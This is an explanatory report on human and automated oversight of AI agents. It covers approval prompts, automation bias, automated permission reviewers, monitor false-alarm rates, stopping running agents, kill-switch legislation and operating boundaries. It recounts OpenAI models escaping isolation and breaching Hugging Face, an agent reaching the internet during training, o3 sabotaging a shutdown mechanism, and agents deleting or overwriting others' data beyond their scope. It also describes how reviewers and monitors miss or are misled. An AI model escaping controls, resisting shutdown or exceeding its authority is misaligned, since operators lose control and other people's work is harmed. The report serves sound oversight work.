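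Despite this result, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business depends on) themselves. The company concedes in its earlier article that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully checks every action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer stories, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves most work to the automated reviewer but checks every call by hand when a session touches production. The advice is sensible, but the experiment does not test it, because none of the testers was an expert guarding their own system.

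### Why people approve dangerous commands

Fatigue is a likely explanation for the decline from 17% to 5%. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so rest breaks might only bring a tired reviewer back to that poor level.

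Dangerous requests are also rare. If the cluster agent makes 144 requests a night and tries something seriously harmful once every five nights, about one request in 720 is dangerous. An engineer who approved every request without reading it would be right 719 times out of 720. She would save a lot of time and go several nights without any sign that she was doing the job badly.

Automation bias adds to the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having contradictory information. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. A permission prompt makes errors of commission more likely because the request implies that the command is a sensible next step.

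Sometimes a reviewer can't tell whether an action is safe. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. Those who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description approved an average of 55% of the unsafe requests, because the prompt did not contain the information they needed. Long sessions and rare targets can't explain the result, since sessions lasted only about 20 minutes and half of the requests were unsafe.

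### Evidence from medicine

Medical trials offer a separate test of automation bias, because each physician sees only a few cases and the researchers make errors common. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

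The physicians who received flawed advice scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. All of them had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Neither fatigue from repeated prompts nor the rarity of errors could have caused the lower scores. The result also supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about awareness as a remedy.

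Expertise partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. If approval gates work similarly, an expert on a production system would catch more than the average tester but still miss a good deal.

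People do weigh the evidence an AI system gives them, but evidence that looks good can mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians who judged that none of the sources supported the wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 of these decisions, while those who thought a source did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. An agent that attaches a plausible reason to a bad command could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

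A trial in ordinary care was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes with and without a chatbot's involvement and found no detectable sign that the physicians had adopted its content directly. This suggests that physicians at work don't simply copy what a chatbot gives them, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a serious error.

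Adding human judgement to a machine's often does not produce better results than the machine alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews later trials, including one from 2026, in which physicians with AI again showed no clear advantage over AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly when making decisions.

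Anthropic's numbers fit this pattern. If a tester had checked each command after the automated reviewer, the two would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The comparison with medicine has limits, because a physician makes her own diagnosis, while a developer asked to approve a command only answers yes or no. That probably makes it easier to approve without thinking.

### Remedies for poor reviewing

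The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. With OpenAI's sandbox and automated reviewer, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues. It is less clear whether people review the remaining prompts more carefully. In Yan's study, participants who saw ten prompts approved slightly more of the overreaching actions than those who saw 18. The sessions were too short to tire anyone much, so the study is weak evidence about people who would otherwise see hundreds of prompts, but it gives no reason to expect fewer prompts alone to make people careful.

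Better information has stronger support. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people different amounts of context:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
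| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The gain from arranging them better was uncertain and may have been zero. Reading 144 requests a night at 33 seconds each would take the engineer about 80 minutes. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so it cannot show whether people would keep reading carefully if only one in 720 were. The findings of Chanda and colleagues suggest that the context should also come from a record that the agent cannot write to, so that a persuasive explanation from the agent does not count as evidence.

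Showing reviewers where to look may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, again planted errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which combined ratings from three different models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. A gate could similarly show an automated reviewer's rating next to each request. But a green rating on a dangerous command might make the person less careful than no rating would.

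Operators could also plant harmless test errors, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and then tells screeners whether they caught them. Anthropic's experiment shows a safe way to do this for agents, by changing the text of the approval prompt but not the command that runs. Planting one command a night would raise the share of dangerous-looking requests on the cluster from one in 720 to about one in 120, and would show operators how many the engineer catches. The method is unproven for this use, because Anthropic planted one command per tester to measure attention and did not test whether feedback improves it.

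A second independent reviewer is the most expensive remedy. If two testers each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would catch about 25%. The real figure would probably be lower, because both would find the same commands hard to read and miss some of the same ones. A second reviewer makes most sense for a few decisions with serious consequences, where both reviewers have time to examine the request separately.

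### The case for an automated reviewer, and its limits

Automated review should be compared with what people actually do, which is often to approve actions without reading them or to turn off the approval step. A model checks the hundredth command as closely as the first, at any hour. In tests on artificial cases, OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of those in which hostile text had hijacked the agent. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved.

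Anthropic describes an internal case similar to the cluster example. An agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

Developers can also improve a reviewer in ways that would be hard with a human workforce. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewer with artificial cases and shared some of its successful attacks. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its agents with hostile text succeeded when the reviewer was on. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helped, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models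 without it.

The main objection is that automated review replaces human judgement with another fallible model. This objection is strongest when the user's request is vague. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite their history.

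Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of Claude Code's reviewer on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "stale" jobs on a cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. Of 142 unsafe actions, 115 went through, partly because edits inside the project skip review, and some of these edits did the same harm as a command the reviewer would have checked. The reviewer allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check.

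Later products have the same weakness. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the same 128 requests. The agents' reviewing models approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions respectively. Stronger reviewing models did not reliably help. One appeared to cut Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but it had refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. These refusals also blocked many more legitimate actions.

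The results depend heavily on the kind of action tested:

| Test | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases of overstepping | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial cases of overstepping | 10% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | no figure |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 81% | 20% |
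| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 54–93% | 10–37% |
| Yang and colleagues, the same actions with the permitted scope stated | 8–26% | 2–3% |

If the reviewer did as well on the cluster as on the clearly dangerous commands, serious errors would fall from one every five nights to about one every 45. At the miss rate Ji and colleagues found, one would still occur about every six nights.

The last row of the table suggests that people can help by stating the scope of a task. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A reviewing model cannot enforce a restriction it has not been told about, however capable it is. The user usually knows whose files she meant, and one sentence saying so improved the reviewers' decisions more than a stronger model did. When the agents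 repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

These statements were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key, but a hurried user's statements often won't be. Yan's participants also show that people may put off deciding when asked for general rules. A restriction for one task, such as "delete only temporary files that belong to this project", is probably easier to write than a policy covering all future deletions.

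A reviewing model is not dependable even with clear instructions. When told the scope, Codex's reviewer classified most out-of-scope actions as unauthorised, yet it approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled their reviewer into approving commands, and that it would not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. An action that must never happen therefore needs a fixed deny rule. One such rule could protect other teams' storage on the cluster, and the automated reviewer could check the remaining requests against a written scope. The few irreversible changes that need a person's approval can wait until the engineer is awake and has time to read them.

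Someone is still accountable for the result when a model reviews an agent's actions. The Gusto engineer who checks his production work by hand told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, so a model that approves actions could reduce their workload but not replace them. Experienced users of Claude Code already seem to divide the work this way. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

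## Watching a running system and stopping it

Some harmful actions get past an approval gate, and others never reach one because no rule marks them as risky. Operators then have to notice the harm while the agent is still working and stop the agent before the harm gets worse. Speed matters as much as accuracy. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within about 12 minutes, but staff needed another two and a half hours to stop it.

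### From the first record to recovery

Suppose the cluster agent starts deleting a folder of another team's results. Six things have to happen:

1. Record: a program outside the agent's control logs the command, the time, the account and the files affected.
2. Detect: a monitor, which can be a set of fixed rules or another AI model, reads the log and marks the deletion as suspicious.
3. Alert: the monitor pages the engineer on call.
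4. Judge: she works out whether the folder holds temporary files or somebody's results.
5. Stop: she halts the agent and anything it has set running.
6. Recover: the team restores the files, finds the cause and decides whether the agent may start again.

Information can get lost between these steps. In July 2026, several OpenAI models got past their isolation controls during security evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had seen agents with disallowed internet access as early as late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July could have stopped the agents, but they did not know enough to realise how significant the activity was.

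The steps also have to be fast enough. Counting from the start of the harmful action, stopping the agent prevents the harm only if:

detection time + decision time + shutdown time < time until the harm is done

Suppose the folder is large and takes ten minutes to delete. The monitor takes one minute to flag the deletion, the engineer takes 15 to wake up, log in and understand the alert, and the shutdown takes one more. The agent therefore stops after 17 minutes, seven minutes after the folder is gone. If software paused the agent as soon as the alert fired, the total would be two minutes and most of the folder would remain.

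Operators can also delay the harm. If the cluster kept deleted files for 24 hours before erasing them, the engineer could respond to the alert in the morning. This is often the cheapest remedy because it requires neither a better monitor nor a night shift.

Some actions, such as sending an email, do their harm at once, so no monitor can meet the condition for them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. The figure is rough because a model made the estimate without seeing what happened downstream. The same share on the cluster would be 16 actions a night, few enough to hold at an approval gate while the monitor covers the rest.

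Many monitors run alongside the agent without delaying its actions. OpenAI's product documentation page *misalignment monitoring* describes one that can stop a conversation once it finds a potential problem. An action may already be finished by then, and OpenAI still advises developers to require human approval for consequential actions.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the cluster's monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The agent takes 2,000 actions a night, and on average one action every five nights is seriously harmful.

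- Real alerts: 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 a night
- False alarms: 0.01 × 1,999.8 ≈ 20 a night

Only about one alert in a hundred is real (0.19 of every 20.19). The engineer would see a real alert roughly every five nights, after about a hundred false ones. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on the harmless actions produces far more false alerts than real ones. Catching every harmful action would barely change the proportion. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

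Twenty false alarms over an eight-hour night is one every 24 minutes. If each takes ten minutes to check, the engineer spends 200 minutes on them, so a real alert has about a 40% chance of arriving while she is busy with a false one. Nobody could do this on call from bed, so the cluster would need a night shift. Whoever worked it would have the same reason to stop reading carefully as someone who answers approval prompts all day.

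Triage by severity helps a great deal. Suppose only 100 of the 2,000 actions can affect anything outside the agent's own project, and these include all the seriously harmful ones. The monitor could page the engineer only for alerts on those 100 actions and leave the rest until morning. Alternatively, a second automated check could filter all alerts before they reach her. In the table, this check is assumed to dismiss 95% of false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of real alerts.

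| Arrangement | False alarms a night | Real alerts a night | Share that are real | Harmful actions with no page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page for every alert | 20 | 0.19 | 1 in 100 | One every 100 nights |
| Second check before paging | 1 | 0.17 | 1 in 7 | One every 34 nights |
| Page only for actions that can affect others | 1 | 0.19 | 1 in 6 | One every 100 nights |

Triage looks better in this example because it misses no harmful actions, but that depends on sorting the actions correctly. Ji and colleagues found that unsafe actions got through Claude Code's gate partly because edits inside a project skipped review. If some harmful actions on the cluster were also inside the project, the engineer would not learn about them until morning.

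OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Each layer can keep some false alarms from reaching people, but it can also dismiss a real alert.

The 95% catch rate is the hardest number in the example to measure in practice. Operators can count false alarms because they check the alerts, but they rarely check the thousands of actions that raised none. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but the company could not confidently measure how much it missed in real traffic. If the cluster's monitor caught only half of the harmful actions, it would miss one every ten nights, but the engineer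 would still see about 20 alerts a night and have little reason to suspect a problem. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

### Approving less and interrupting more

A developer who watches an agent work is also a monitor, and she knows what she asked for. A February 2026 Anthropic study measured how this supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

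Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they have little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that rules should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene, and should not require them to approve every action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less positive about the same figures, pointing out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. That could be sensible, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and most were probably routine.

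The figures are good evidence that people change how they supervise, but weak evidence that they get better at it. A user can make the same correction by refusing a prompt or by interrupting a turn, so someone who switches prompts off might interrupt more often without being any more watchful. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to continue, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks.

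Users' reasons for interrupting an agent have little to do with safety. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey in which 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. A smaller share, 51%, said they intervened because the agent had changed more than they asked for, which is closer to a safety concern.

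*SWE-chat* (2026) provides an independent check, using sessions from public code projects whose developers had agreed to share them. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. These rates were similar whether the agent or the user wrote the code, but the security of the code differed. An automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written more than 99% of the committed code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Differences between the projects may explain some of that gap. Still, users who left the coding to the agent objected about as often and ended up with less secure code, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of how well people supervise.

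Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. But *SWE-chat* found such pauses in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted the agent. Operators should therefore be wary of relying on an agent to ask when it is unsure.

Neither study shows that experienced users supervise better, because neither measured how many harmful actions occurred and how many of them users stopped in time. The default in Claude Code has also changed since February, from asking the user for approval to automated review, so new users now start by giving it much of the freedom that experienced users used to choose to give it. The findings also don't cover the case of the cluster at three in the morning, because the study's figures on approval and interruption come from interactive sessions, in which only one turn in a thousand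 lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

### Stopping more than one process

Ending the agent's process prevents new commands, but anything the agent has already started may carry on. It could have queued 40 jobs that will begin at four o'clock whether or not the agent is still there. A full stop therefore involves several tasks:

- Halt the agent's jobs and any other agents it has started. In *SWE-chat*, the agent handed at least one task to another agent in 48% of Claude Code sessions.
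- Revoke its passwords and access tokens, which a leftover script or a second copy could still use.
- Prevent a restart. Many clusters automatically relaunch programs that crash, which would bring the agent straight back. OpenAI's product monitor can recognise when some kinds of request continue a stopped conversation, and block them.
- Preserve the logs, then find and reverse changes that the agent only partly completed.

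Revoking access and repairing the damage may not be enough if nobody understands the cause. After the security incident on 5 July, OpenAI's staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected internal service and resumed the evaluations. They did not yet understand the wider problem, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access. Staff began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, after another alert. This time the company also quarantined the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the main model involved. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

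Stopping a system abruptly can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving a dataset between two disks, copying each file and then deleting the original. If an engineer stops it halfway, each disk holds half of the dataset. Another team's job might then read one half and produce wrong results without any error message. The agent could instead copy everything, check the copy and only then delete the originals. At least one complete copy would then exist at every point, so the engineer could stop the agent safely.

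Operators can provide both an orderly stop and an emergency cut-off. An orderly stop lets the agent finish or undo its current step, within a limit of perhaps a minute. An emergency cut-off immediately removes the agent's access to storage and the network. An orderly stop suits a job that is merely using too much disk space. If the current step is causing the harm, or the agent might misuse the extra minute, the engineer should use the emergency cut-off, even though it may leave work half-finished. The alert should include instructions for choosing between the two, so that the engineer doesn't have to work it out during an incident.

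Minor faults may not justify stopping the system. *Wink* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically nudges a misbehaving coding agent back on course. This could spare the engineer some interruptions, but it is a poor response to an agent that is deleting someone else's files.

### Two and a half hours, and the 30-minute rule

In the September incident, an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a training sandbox. According to Stan, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

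Nearly 150 of the roughly 160 minutes between first contact and shutdown passed after a person had acknowledged the alert, so detection was a small part of the delay. The cluster agent takes an action about every 14 seconds, so it would take about 625 actions in two and a half hours. OpenAI later paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the one involved.

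On 26 August, nearly four weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a stricter rule for the most severe alerts. Responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was in that category, the run should have stopped about two hours sooner. If it was not, OpenAI's severity grading arguably needed review, since an agent in training had got through a barrier meant to isolate it.

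The rule is still a good one because it settles what happens when nobody is sure whether an alert is real. Without it, a responder may keep investigating while the agent keeps working. But the rule only works for a small number of alerts. If the cluster's engineer spent the full 30 minutes on each of 20 false alarms, she would need ten hours, and her night is only eight hours long.

Thirty minutes may also be too long. TechSpot reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, so an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone met their targets. That might be soon enough to interrupt an intrusion that unfolds over days, but it would be too late to save a folder deleted within ten minutes. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. An automatic stop failed in September, so operators who depend on one should test it regularly,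 for instance by triggering it on a harmless run and timing how long everything takes to halt.

### Rules that require a way to stop

A rule can apply to the model itself or to the company that runs it. A model that accepts shutdown is easier to stop in an orderly way because it can help finish or undo its current step. But an emergency cut-off is still needed even if a rule requires models to accept shutdown. In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in seven of 100 test runs, despite explicit instructions to allow itself to be shut down. Its successors may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to build a cut-off that works without the model's cooperation.

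US lawmakers have focused on companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In a "loss-of-control scenario", the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises such a scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend.

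Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill covering AI systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the system earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. The maximum daily fine would be $2 million, or $20 million for a company that disobeyed an emergency order. In late November, the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

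A government order is far too slow for an incident like September's. It makes more sense for a lasting danger, such as a widely used model that turns out to behave badly for many customers. For faster incidents, the useful part of the bill is the requirement that the company keep a working means of shutdown, which its own staff could use within minutes.

The bill also leaves out much of the activity that prompted it. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast. The breach began during such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The September agent was still in training, so the bill probably wouldn't cover it either.

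A Senate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave companies in control of the switch. Stan reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. She also cites experts who doubt that one switch could be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world, which engineers design so that no single failure takes the service down, and the developer may not control all of them. A company would need to know where every copy is running before it could promise to stop them all. On 18 September, two days before OpenAI's automatic stop failed, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

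## Defining what a system may do

Monitoring works better when someone has written down in advance what the agent may do. Otherwise, an engineer responding to an alert has to work out both what the agent did and whether it had permission. The most developed model for such a document comes from automated driving, where a vehicle that is safe on a dry motorway can be dangerous on an icy lane.

### The conditions a vehicle can handle

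SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term operational design domain for the conditions under which a driving system is designed to work. These can include places, weather, times of day and types of road or traffic. For example, a vehicle might be designed to drive only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A truck might be designed to carry parts only by day, along fixed roads from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

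A UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the geographic limits, roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic in the system's operating domain, according to the law firm summary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026).

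Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle drives safely within its stated operating conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a driver. If they cannot show this, they may have to narrow the conditions. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in February, would similarly require a driving system to recognise the limits of its operating domain and respond when a condition is no longer met.

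Detection is difficult because conditions change from moment to moment. In one of SAE's examples, a highway system that needs visible lane lines keeps driving over a short faded stretch by using other cues, such as a digital map and the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear for longer, it prompts the driver to take over. In its standard for specifying these domains, ISO (2023) accepts that no practical definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet. It therefore calls for objective limits and a fallback for when the vehicle reaches them. An objective limit would be "more than 10 millimetres of rain an hour" rather than "heavy rain".

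SAE calls the vehicle's safe state the minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Who must achieve it depends on the level of automation. A level 3 vehicle can ask a person to take over, and keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking. A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. Level 5 vehicles have no restricted domain.

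The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticises this definition for failing to distinguish the state a vehicle can reach from the state it should reach. If the minimal risk condition were whatever state the vehicle managed to reach, every vehicle would achieve it. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, and the vehicle stops in a live traffic lane because it can't detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping there may be the best it can do, but it is still a failure, because the rest of the vehicle works and the shoulder is within reach.

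### What carries over to an agent

Much of this carries over. The cluster's operators can set objective conditions, such as "the monitor is running", check them with software and define a safe state for when a condition fails. The overnight agent has to behave like a level 4 vehicle, since nobody is ready to take over within seconds. The Stanford distinction also applies. "Every dataset has at least one complete copy" is a better safe state than "the agent has stopped", which would hold even if the agent stopped halfway through moving a dataset.

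*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the operational design domain to agents based on language models. The domain covers what is legitimate as well as what is possible. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it. Under this design, software removes any part of a plan that falls outside the domain, and leaving the domain triggers a minimal risk condition. Legitimacy matters at least as much on the cluster, where a password may give an agent access to far more than its task requires.

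An agent differs from a vehicle mainly in that nobody can list its possible actions in advance. A vehicle can do only a few things, chiefly steer, accelerate and brake, so its operating domain mostly describes its surroundings. An agent with a command line can run any program it can write. The 95 standard letters, digits, spaces and symbols can form about 4 × 10³⁹ different 20-character commands. Nearly all of them are meaningless, but nobody could review the rest. An agent's boundary therefore has to limit things that people can list, such as files, accounts, destinations and amounts. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) accordingly proposes new categories for general AI systems, including the users and other people involved.

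SAE's driving rules let a vehicle operate outside its domain temporarily while it performs its fallback. An AI agent should not have the same exception, because it could delete or move more files in the name of cleaning up. Its boundary should apply until it has stopped completely.

### The parts of a boundary

Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account" (a login that a program uses). The written procedure covers permitted tools and targets, prohibited actions, required checks, when to stop or ask for help, and which actions a person must confirm. Operators then have to turn this procedure into permissions and gates that the agent cannot waive.

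It makes sense to combine permissions with procedures because each covers a weakness of the other. Permissions don't determine which of two permitted experiments the agent should run first, and a procedure can't protect a file if the agent misreads the procedure. The comparison with a junior employee is imperfect, though. A manager who has watched someone work well for a year can reasonably give them more access, but a model update can suddenly change how an agent behaves.

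A fuller boundary has nine parts:

| Part | What it settles | Mistake it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which job the agent is doing | Using a permitted tool for something unrelated |
| Tools | Which programs it may call | Changing passwords during a file clean-up |
| Data | What it may read, change and pass on | Copying private records into a report |
| Network destinations | Which outside systems it may contact | Uploading results to a public site |
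| Spending | How much money, computing time and storage it may use | Filling the cluster with its own jobs |
| Duration | When it may work and when its permission ends | Leaving jobs running for days |
| People affected | Whose work or property it may alter | Cancelling another team's experiment |
| Approval | Which actions wait for a reviewer | Deleting final results without a second opinion |
| Stopping or asking | When it must not continue by itself | Guessing who owns a folder |

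Purpose is the hardest part for software to check, but it helps the agent and a reviewer judge requests that the other parts do not settle. The limits must also still apply when the agent passes work to a second agent. In that case, Pan and colleagues want every consequential action checked against the original authorisation, because a summary passed between agents may have left out a restriction.

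### Allowlists, denylists and rules about outcomes

An allowlist permits only the actions it names, while a denylist permits everything except the actions it names. People will forget things when writing either list, but the consequences differ. If the cluster's operators wrote an allowlist that omitted 1% of the harmless actions the agent needs, it would block about 20 of the agent's 2,000 actions a night, and somebody would probably notice by morning. If they instead wrote a denylist that omitted a tenth of seriously harmful actions, one would get past the list about every 50 nights, at the assumed rate of one such action every five nights. The operators would discover the omission only after the damage was done.

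An allowlist is therefore the better default wherever mistakes could be serious. For agents in cybersecurity tests, Pan and colleagues recommend blocking all network access except to listed targets. But an allowlist with broad entries restricts little. If it lets a system run any script, for example, the system can do almost anything. A denylist is still useful for making exceptions to a broad permission, such as "write to the project's storage, but never to its archive".

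Both kinds of list can miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the email tool and the recipient were both allowed, but the attachment's contents were not.

A rule about outcomes can cover such cases. The agent could obey a rule about actions, such as "Do not run the delete command outside the project folder", and still destroy another team's file by overwriting it. The rule "No other team may lose a file through the agent's work" covers every way the agent could cause that harm. But to prevent an outcome, somebody has to predict which actions will cause it. A rule about actions is easier to check in time but leaves gaps, such as the unreviewed file edits in Ji and colleagues' tests.

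Operators can often get much of the benefit of both by placing the check where the effect occurs. For example, a storage system can refuse any change to another team's files, whichever command the agent uses. Doshi and colleagues' rule about private data in emails works similarly. For harms without such a checkpoint, operators should state the outcome they want to avoid and derive rules about actions from it, so that a reviewer facing an unlisted action still knows what the rules are meant to protect.

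### Grading by reversibility and severity

How strict a rule should be depends on how bad the harm could be and whether anybody could undo it. On the cluster, the grades might look like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | Start a small job in the agent's own project: allow and log | Permanently delete the agent's own temporary files: allow up to a limit |
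| Serious harm | Take the project's shared results page offline: ask first | Delete another team's results: forbid |

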